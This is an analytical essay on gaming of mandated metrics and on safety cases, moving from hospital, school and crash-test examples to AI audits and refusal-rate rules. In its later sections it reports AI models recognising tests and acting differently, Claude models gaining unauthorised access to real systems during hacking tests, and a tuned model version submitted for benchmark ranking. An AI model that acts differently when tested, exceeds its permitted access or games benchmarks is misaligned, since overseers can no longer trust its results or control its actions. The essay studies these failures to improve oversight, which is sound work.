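Later studies found that much of it was. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared changes in England with changes in Scotland over the same years. The targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days, and the longest waits by considerably more. The amount of emergency care did not fall, and the quality measures studied did not get worse. But hospitals had suspended or removed some patients from the lists, apparently without harming their health. A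 national average can hide serious harm at one eye clinic, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Hospitals' responses to the A&E target look at first like a clear case of gaming. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, found in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that more than 10% of patients left A&E in the last 10 minutes before the four-hour limit. Hospitals also admitted about 12% more patients, many with minor problems, plausibly to stop the clock. This raised the average cost per patient by £95, or 5%.

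Yet the target probably saved lives. The researchers estimated how long waits would have been without it and found that it shortened them by about 20 minutes on average. Among the patients affected, the share who died within a year of the visit fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The reductions were largest for conditions that need fast treatment, such as sepsis and stroke, and there was no effect for several cancers, where a few minutes make no difference. This pattern makes it more likely that shorter waits were the cause. The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), reports a 14% reduction in mortality, while a fall from 9% to 8.7% is a reduction of only 3%. A likely explanation is that the journal version counts deaths over a shorter period after the visit.

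A hospital can falsify its waiting times, but the easiest honest way to meet the waiting-time target is to treat people sooner, which is what patients need. The target worked less well for the aspects of care it left out.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

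Early studies were favorable. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Other researchers found that poorly rated hospitals had changed how they worked and that highly rated ones had gained patients.

These studies counted only people who had the operation. Suppose 80 of a surgeon's 100 patients are fairly healthy, with a 1% risk of dying in surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% risk of dying if they have the operation and 20% if they don't. If the surgeon operates on everyone, an average of 2.8 patients die, or 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away 10 of the very ill, the death rate among those who have surgery falls to 2%. But an average of two of the 10 rejected patients also die, so total deaths rise to 3.8. Adjusting for illness solves this only if the official records include everything the surgeon can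 see.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided the problem in *Is More Information Better?* by studying about 1.77 million elderly people who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over which patients arrive. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart attack patients showed no such change. The number of bypass operations rose, but only for healthier people. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. Deaths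 in this group rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the New York figures began to affect surgeons, but did not rise significantly under the other.

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they now accepted only healthier candidates. But the report cards also had benefits, as sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. The study ends in 1994, so it could not detect any later improvement by surgeons, and its case against the report cards is strongest for the first few years.

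An AI system that can decline cases creates the same problem. A medical chatbot that refuses hard questions will look more accurate, and a regulator who sees only its answers won't know what happened to the patients whose questions it refused.

### School tests and a second test to check them

American states have long rewarded or punished schools for their pupils' test scores. The states also take part in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils. Individual schools have little reason to prepare for it.

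Results on the two tests can differ greatly. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). In Texas during the 1990s, minority pupils' gains were much larger on the state test than on NAEP. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

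State scores have continued to rise faster than NAEP scores. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. On average, state scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014. From 2015, state scores rose by 0.041 and NAEP scores fell by 0.008. The researchers don't attribute the whole gap to inflated scores, since state tests may cover skills that NAEP does not.

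Some of the inflation in school scores comes from cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for classes whose scores jumped and then fell back the next year, and whose answer sheets had odd patterns, such as long runs of identical answers. In 2002 the city let them test the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the first exam, under conditions that prevented cheating.

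| Chicago classes in 2002 | Gain since 2001 on the original reading test | Gain since 2001 on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Probably cheated | 28.8 points | 12.6 |
| Weak teaching, probably hidden by cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The citywide average gain in reading was 14.3 points. Classes with suspicious answers lost about half or more of their gains, while classes that had improved honestly kept theirs.

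Mandated metrics can also encourage cheating. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back some pupils who failed the test. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating rose sharply after these changes in low-scoring classes but not in average or strong ones, which faced little risk of penalties. Their estimate of cheating is a minimum because their method misses many cases. In a simulation where they changed six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the change less than 60% of the time.

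Mandated testing also did some good. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, studied the federal law that required every state to test its pupils and intervene in weak schools. They used national test scores to compare states that already had such policies with states that did not. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations, a substantial increase, but they found no gain in reading.

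Researchers could separate real gains from false ones only because a second test existed. The second test can also make the first more useful. For the period since 2015, reardon and colleagues estimated how far each method typically misses a state's true two-year change on NAEP:

- 0.087 standard deviations for the state test alone
- 0.046 for NAEP alone, because it tests few pupils
- 0.022 for a statistical combination of the two.

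Part of the combination's advantage comes from pulling every state's estimate towards the national average. Assuming every state had the average change would already give a typical error of about 0.032. The rest comes from the state tests, which are biased but very precise. A regulator could use the same approach for AI, with a large public benchmark that developers run often and a small secret test that shows how much to discount the benchmark results.

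### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes cars into barriers and rates them from "good" to "poor". Insurers pay for injuries, so they have a financial reason to want accurate ratings.

The institute has checked its ratings against real crashes. Drivers of cars rated good in its main frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. In crashes that hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die. In 2010, a Swedish study of police records found a similar pattern for Europe's star ratings. The risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 points either way. Buyers of safer cars may also drive more carefully, but that mostly prevents crashes, and these studies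 measure what happens once a crash occurs.

Manufacturers know exactly how the institute will crash their cars, since the procedure is public. Advance knowledge undermines this test less than the emissions test because a car can't easily do well in a crash test without protecting the dummy, and what protects the dummy usually protects a person.

Some manufacturers still improved only the side of the car that the institute tested. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes that involve only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, and many manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating there too. The institute started rating the passenger side in 2017.

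The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its side test harder in 2021, with a heavier and faster barrier, because almost every new car was already rated good and people were still dying in side crashes. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs got a good rating in the new test. When nearly every car gets a good rating, the rating no longer helps buyers choose or manufacturers improve.

### Face recognition tests on secret photographs

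The closest example to AI regulation is NIST's testing of face recognition software, itself a form of AI. For more than two decades, NIST has compared software from companies and universities. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers using millions of photographs the developers never see, from sources such as visa applications and police records.

Face recognition software can make a false match, which treats two people as the same person, or fail to recognise someone. NIST fixes the false match rate and compares how often the software fails to recognise people, so developers can't pick a flattering trade-off between the two errors.

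The tests showed rapid progress. In NIST's 2018 report, the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. Since the photographs were secret, the software can't have improved by memorising answers.

In December 2019, NIST reported how errors differed between demographic groups in 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When comparing two photographs to check an identity, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. False matches were also more common for women than for men. If a passport gate wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000 from one group, a hundredfold difference means it accepts one in 100 from another.

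Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have the large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap when searching a database. NIST could make these comparisons because its records included sex and either race or country of birth, information that New York's hiring auditors often lack.

A good result in NIST's face recognition tests is weaker evidence of how a system will perform on poor photographs. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Its system, which often relied on low-quality images, had produced thousands of false matches, and staff had followed or accused innocent customers.

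### Conditions that separated the cases

| Metric | Who produced the score | Did the people being tested know the test? | Could they easily raise the score alone? | Did anyone check it against outside evidence? | Did the test change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European car emissions before 2017 | Manufacturers and laboratories they paid | Yes | Yes, with software or test tolerances | Rarely | Rarely |
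| English waiting times | Hospitals and ambulance services | Yes | Yes, by altering records | Some surveys and later studies | Limits tightened, but checks stayed weak |
| Surgeons' death rates | The state, from hospitals' records | Yes | Yes, by avoiding sick patients | Later studies | Little in the first years |
| State school tests | Schools gave the tests | Largely | Yes, by coaching or cheating | Yes, NAEP | Every few years |
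| Crash ratings | An institute that insurers fund | Yes | With difficulty | Yes, deaths and injuries | Repeatedly |
| Face recognition | NIST | No, the photographs were secret | With difficulty | Only partly | New photographs and tests |

The six cases in the table have good evidence but are not a random sample, so they can only suggest which conditions matter. Independent testing was not enough, since Volkswagen's cars passed an independent agency's tests. In the two better cases, crash tests and NIST's tests, developers find it hard to raise their scores without improving the product. Crash tests are hard to cheat because of physics, even though they are public, while NIST's tests rely on hidden photographs. A metric with neither protection needs unusually good checks on real outcomes.

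The two better cases, IIHS crash ratings and NIST face recognition tests, do not impose legal pass marks. Governments separately require crash tests, but IIHS publishes its ratings to inform buyers, and developers choose whether to submit face recognition software to NIST. These cases are better evidence for fixed test protocols than for minimum scores. They may have succeeded partly because they put less pressure on the people being tested, although car manufacturers compete hard for good ratings. The four-hour limit in A&E is the best evidence here for a compulsory target, but it worked with constant pressure from ministers and had real drawbacks.

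### The conditions AI systems meet

AI systems could meet the hidden-data condition more easily than most products, because a secret set of questions costs little to reuse. NIST has shown that the method works for software, but it works less well for large commercial models that run on the developer's own computers.

Independent testing is technically possible, but few laws require it. Most providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act will assess themselves, and Chinese providers may write their own test questions. Agencies such as CAISI do test some models independently.

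AI systems differ most in whether real outcomes can be checked. Police record fatal crashes, whoever made the car. A regulator could compare a melanoma app's answers with later biopsies and cancer registers, if it also followed the people the app reassured. A hiring tool is harder to check, because an employer learns how well the people it hired perform but almost nothing about those it rejected. The early bypass studies similarly had no data on patients whom surgeons had turned away. Nobody keeps a register of pupils harmed by a school chatbot's advice.

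Of these cases, general-purpose models have the scores that are easiest to raise without improving what is being measured. A manufacturer has to rebuild a car's structure to improve its side-crash rating, which takes years, while a developer can retrain a model on questions like those in a benchmark within days. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise laboratory tests, but language models can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training.

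Tests are also harder to revise for AI. The crash-test institute took about five years to extend its edge-of-the-car test to the passenger side. That delay was tolerable because car designs last for years and a car's frame does not change after sale. A chatbot's developer can replace the model behind the same product name several times in that period, so a test would need to cover each new version as well as each new trick.

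## Can a system comply and still be unsafe, and would a safety case do better?

A system can meet every written requirement and still be unsafe, even if nobody games a score. Some safety engineers therefore want developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can expose problems that a list of metrics misses, but safety cases have also failed badly.

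### How a compliant system can be unsafe

Some requirements cover the company but not its product. In 2010, French regulators found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, which carried the CE mark. The company's outside assessor, TÜV Rheinland, had checked the design documents and audited the quality system during pre-announced visits, but this did not reveal PIP's fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such assessors had no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits. EU law now requires surprise audits of companies that make high-risk medical devices.

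Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 likewise cover how a company manages AI. A well-managed company is presumably more likely to build safe products, but there is little evidence of how much more likely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends examining both the process and its results, because either alone gives an incomplete picture. The researchers tried this on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support. They assume that good processes lead to better systems and acknowledge that proving this would take long studies across several fields.

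A law can also hold a company to promises that are too vague to break. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for significant actions like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause complies whether or not it pauses. The scores cover only what the documents promise, so a company may do more in practice.

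The tested version may also differ from the one people use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version ranked about 32nd. Updates can create a similar gap unintentionally. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

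Even an unchanged model can behave differently in real use than in testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but it would have been less useful for judging whether a model met a pass mark, which depends on the actual rate.

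Some harms come from hazards that nobody listed. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But its designers had not accounted for such pedestrians, so it kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path. The software could have scored well on an official test that included only pedestrians on crosswalks.

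A safety test can create a hazard that its testers overlook. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, which the company found while gathering transcripts to share with outside evaluators.

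Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 company frameworks scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrated on familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Finally, people may take confidence from a certificate or audit without reading its scope. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, publicised an outside audit with a quotation that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit had covered one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Even if the auditor did that job well, an employer who read only the announcement could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the audit covered HireVue's other products, including the facial analysis the company was then abandoning.

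### A small safety case with one metric inside it

Britain made offshore oil operators submit safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to explain why its own platform was safe, in addition to following general rules.

In a safety case, the developer states a claim, breaks it into sub-claims and backs each one with evidence. Suppose the maker of the melanoma app claims that adults who check their moles at home with the app are at least as likely to see a doctor in time about a melanoma as they would be without it. A small, invented case might look like this:

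| Sub-claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The app warns users about at least 90% of the melanomas they photograph | An independent laboratory found that it caught 372 of 400, or 93% | Do the people and phones in the test resemble the app's users? |
| Most users who get a warning see a doctor in time | Of 500 users the maker followed up, 425 did, or 85% | What happened to users who did not reply? |
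| False reassurance does not outweigh the benefit | A survey asked users what they would have done without the app | Are the answers believable? |
| The version on sale is the one the laboratory tested | Release records, and a rule that retraining triggers a new test | Who checks the records? |

The first row reports sensitivity. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 95%, so the evidence only just supports the sub-claim.

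Suppose that 1,000 users have a melanoma. The app warns 930 of them, and about 790 of those see a doctor in time. Assume that none of the 70 people it wrongly reassures do. If 400 of the 1,000 would have seen a doctor in time without the app, about 390 more people get timely care with it. But the app may mostly attract people who are already worried about a mole. If 850 would have gone in time anyway, the app leaves about 60 more people without timely care.

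The app's sensitivity is 93% in both situations, so a 90% pass mark would accept it in both. Whether the app helps depends on what users would have done without it, which its sensitivity does not measure. A reviewer who sees this can ask the maker for better evidence on that point, or for a change to the product, such as telling anyone with a changing mole to see a doctor whatever the app answers.

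Writing out the sub-claims also shows how doubts add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of four independent sub-claims, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. A buyer shown four test certificates, each with 95% confidence, could easily feel more confident than that.

### Car safety uses numbers and arguments

The car industry has standards of both kinds. ISO 26262, the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety in cars, grades hazards from A to D. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could stay in control. For the upper three grades, the standard offers numerical targets for hardware:

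| Grade | Share of hardware faults that cannot cause danger on their own | Share of the remaining faults that do not stay hidden | Dangerous random failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Under 1 in 10 million |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Under 1 in 10 million |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Under 1 in 100 million |

A hidden fault is one that does nothing until a second fault makes it dangerous. If people drive 10 million cars of one model for 300 hours a year each, the strictest failure-rate target would allow up to 30 dangerous failures a year across all of them.

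Engineers can estimate such rates because they have decades of data on how often chips and other components fail, and these failures are roughly random. A software flaw, by contrast, causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The hardware in Uber's test car could have met every target above without preventing Herzberg's death. ISO 26262 addresses design and software errors mainly by requiring careful development, and it too requires a safety case.

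UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. The developer decides what "acceptably safe" means, argues that the vehicle meets that definition, and has the argument independently assessed. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. It does contain long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to consider, which makes it less likely that everyone involved will overlook a hazard such as jaywalkers. Developers use metrics to check whether particular claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is on the road.

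ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for AI in road vehicles, also calls for an argument that the system's remaining errors are acceptable. It leaves developers to choose and defend suitable metrics and targets.

Car standards set their firmest numerical requirements where engineers best understand the failures. A few AI functions come fairly close to that level of understanding, such as a passport gate that compares faces under controlled lighting. A chatbot that talks to children about anything they like does not, and a target of one dangerous answer in 100 million would be of little use if nobody could measure the rate.

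### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in 2011 for inviting confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is, so Leveson thought they should try to show that it is unsafe. A team defending the melanoma app, for instance, might ask its regular customers whether they saw a doctor, but never look for people who deleted the app after a reassuring answer and later needed surgery.

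This criticism seems right about people's incentives, but it isn't a reason to prefer a pass mark, since a company that needs to pass a test has the same incentive to look for favourable evidence. Some supporters of safety cases now record possible objections, which they call defeaters, in the case itself, and the developer has to answer each one. This works best if people outside the development team write the objections.

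A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the British inquiry into the accident, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case could have prevented it. But the people preparing the case assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The contractor, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

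The Nimrod met the requirement to have a safety case but was still unsafe, so compliance does not guarantee safety under this approach either. Haddon-Cave still did not recommend abandoning safety cases. The inquiry's report proposed shorter ones that the people who operate the aircraft could understand and use, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

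Catching a bad safety case takes skilled, expensive reviewers. If reviewing the melanoma case took a dermatologist, a statistician and a software engineer four weeks each, or 480 hours in total, a regulator reviewing 1,000 systems a year at that rate would need about 270 full-time specialists. Marking the answers to China's test for the same number of systems, at about 27 hours each, would take 15 people. Every significant update would increase the difference. The 480 hours are a guess, but even a quarter of that would require far more expertise than marking answers does.

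A safety case also depends on the quality of the tests it cites. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself says calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built.

### METR judges an argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, addresses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The report supports its conclusion with eight claims, the seventh of which is that the company's analysis of how things could go wrong is sufficient. A developer that publishes only benchmark scores doesn't have to defend that claim, although anyone who relies on the scores assumes it.

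Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims are weaker, at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each of the four cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they cut them to one eighty-first. But if the four share a weakness, the combined evidence may be little stronger than one piece. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may notice when they are being tested.

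The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

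A pass or fail result could not have conveyed that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but rested on a reason that may not last. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers of advanced AI typically use in safety cases: the model is unable to do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. By METR's account, Anthropic relied mainly on the first argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable.

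Reviewers can also catch errors in the evidence. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic argument, from February, that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

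Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by mid-July, but still agreed that the risk was low. Applying a threshold in a company's policy can therefore take as much judgement as assessing the argument around it.

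Outside review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review of the misalignment argument as "relatively lightweight", and it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's account instead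 of Anthropic's.

How much that is worth depends on METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to publish serious criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic decides how much METR sees.

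Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards structure, but a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" is still difficult to refute.

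### Proposals that combine the two

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose dividing the work into layers. General AI standards would fix the test methods and the form of the evidence, and sector standards would set the thresholds. Each provider would then maintain an assurance case, which is much the same as a safety case, and update it after retraining or when the data or conditions of use change.

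For the melanoma app, a general standard could specify how to measure sensitivity and report its uncertainty. A medical standard could set minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease rates. The maker would still have to argue that users who get a warning see a doctor. Providers would also have to list the functions and interactions they had not yet tested and say when they would test them. This would help buyers who tend to overlook the limits of a certificate.

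Bisconti and Galisai support standards but concede that current AI evaluation is immature, that no general standard can set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, and that repeating a full evaluation after each change may cost too much. They propose monitoring some properties continuously and fully reassessing the system only after significant changes. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for harm. Their layered approach fits a melanoma app better than a general chatbot, which may give medical advice, tutor a child and write software, and so belongs to no single sector.

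Brundage and colleagues focus on the auditor and propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from mostly assessing a particular system to examining the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which TÜV Rheinland could not do with PIP.

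Level 1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI. For the companies closest to the leading edge, they recommend level 2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption stopped being true, so an audit of last month's model could not be used as assurance for this month's. Auditors could also define their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company had picked.

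Brundage and colleagues also concede that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and they want a separate body to oversee the auditors, as there is for accounting firms in the United States, and alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and would gain from more demand for audits, although this does not make the problems they describe less real.

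Each proposal accepts a point that supporters of the other approach have long made. Bisconti and Galisai want shared, repeatable tests, but they rely on an argument to connect the results to safety. Brundage and colleagues want expert judgement, but they ask for standardised and, where feasible, automated procedures so that different auditors would reach similar conclusions. The audit levels could still mislead people who do not look them up. A customer who sees that a chatbot has a level 1 audit may not realise how much of the audit relies on the company's own account.

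## What evidence would justify mandating a particular metric?

A mandated AI metric stands in for harm that nobody can observe before release. Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint in much the same way, taking a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as heart attacks. A regulator that accepts a poor surrogate may approve a drug that harms patients, so statisticians have worked out over decades what evidence is needed before relying on one.

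### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Researchers use surrogates because the real outcome may take years to appear, or may be so rare that a trial would need a huge number of patients. Some early definitions asked for little more than a good correlation between the two. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter requirement: a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate should also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. The central condition is roughly

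P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate readings, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. If two drugs bring patients to the same blood pressure but more people die on one of them, blood pressure fails as a surrogate for comparing those drugs. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, or the condition would be trivial.

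A surrogate is only valid for particular treatments. For example, Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs, which protect the heart in a different way.

Few surrogates meet this condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Statisticians have since developed looser tests. One checks across many trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most.

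The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known warning against relying on correlation. People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these beats, but as the trial's first publication, *Preliminary report* (1989), explains, nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the surrogate measure, before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo.

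For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the final count in Journal Watch (1991), after an average of 10 months, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Extra heartbeats did correlate with death, but the drugs that suppressed them also affected the heart in other ways. An AI metric that correlates with safety across today's systems is like extra heartbeats before the CAST trial, because the correlation doesn't show that changing the metric would reduce harm. A mandate gives developers a reason to change their scores, so the regulator needs to know how that affects harm.

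The CAST result can also mislead people who apply it too broadly. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors applied it to many heart conditions that the trial had not covered. Evidence for an AI metric has the same limit, so a study of hiring tools provides little evidence about school chatbots.

### Six kinds of evidence

A regulator could ask for the following before mandating an AI metric:

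1. **A defined property.** Outsiders can tell which behaviour the metric reflects and what it leaves out.
2. **Repeatable results.** Different laboratories that test the same system get about the same score.
3. **A link to harm in use.** When developers raise the score, fewer people come to harm.
4. **Information beyond general capability.** The score predicts harm better than the system's general ability does.
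5. **Resistance to gaming.** The link to harm survives once developers know that the score matters.
6. **Benefit above cost.** The rule prevents enough harm to justify its cost, and does better than a flexible rule that lets developers choose their metrics.

The amount of evidence should depend on the rule. A duty to report a score mainly requires a defined property and repeatable results, because readers can then decide how much weight to give the score. A pass mark requires all six, since it can keep a useful system off the market or reassure people about a dangerous one.

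### The refusal rate as a test case

One obvious candidate is the refusal rate, which a laboratory measures by sending a chatbot a fixed set of, say, 1,000 harmful requests and reporting the share it refuses. China's standard sets a 95% pass mark for a metric of this kind.

Refusal is easier to define than safety, but choosing which requests to test is difficult. Prentice discusses a similar problem in a proposal to use "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death when comparing screening programmes. The definition had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out were rarely fatal, and strict enough that screened and unscreened women diagnosed with advanced cancer had the same risk of dying. A bank of requests about only weapons and drugs leaves out other serious harms, while one that includes every question about medicine doses contains some that a chatbot should answer. The metric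 is acceptable as a measure of whether a chatbot refuses particular requests, but not as a definition of safety.

Repeatability depends on the grader. Suppose that on 30 of the 1,000 requests the chatbot gives a warning and then part of the dangerous information. A laboratory that counts these as refusals might report 96%, while one that doesn't would report 93%, so the chatbot would pass a 95% mark in only one of them.

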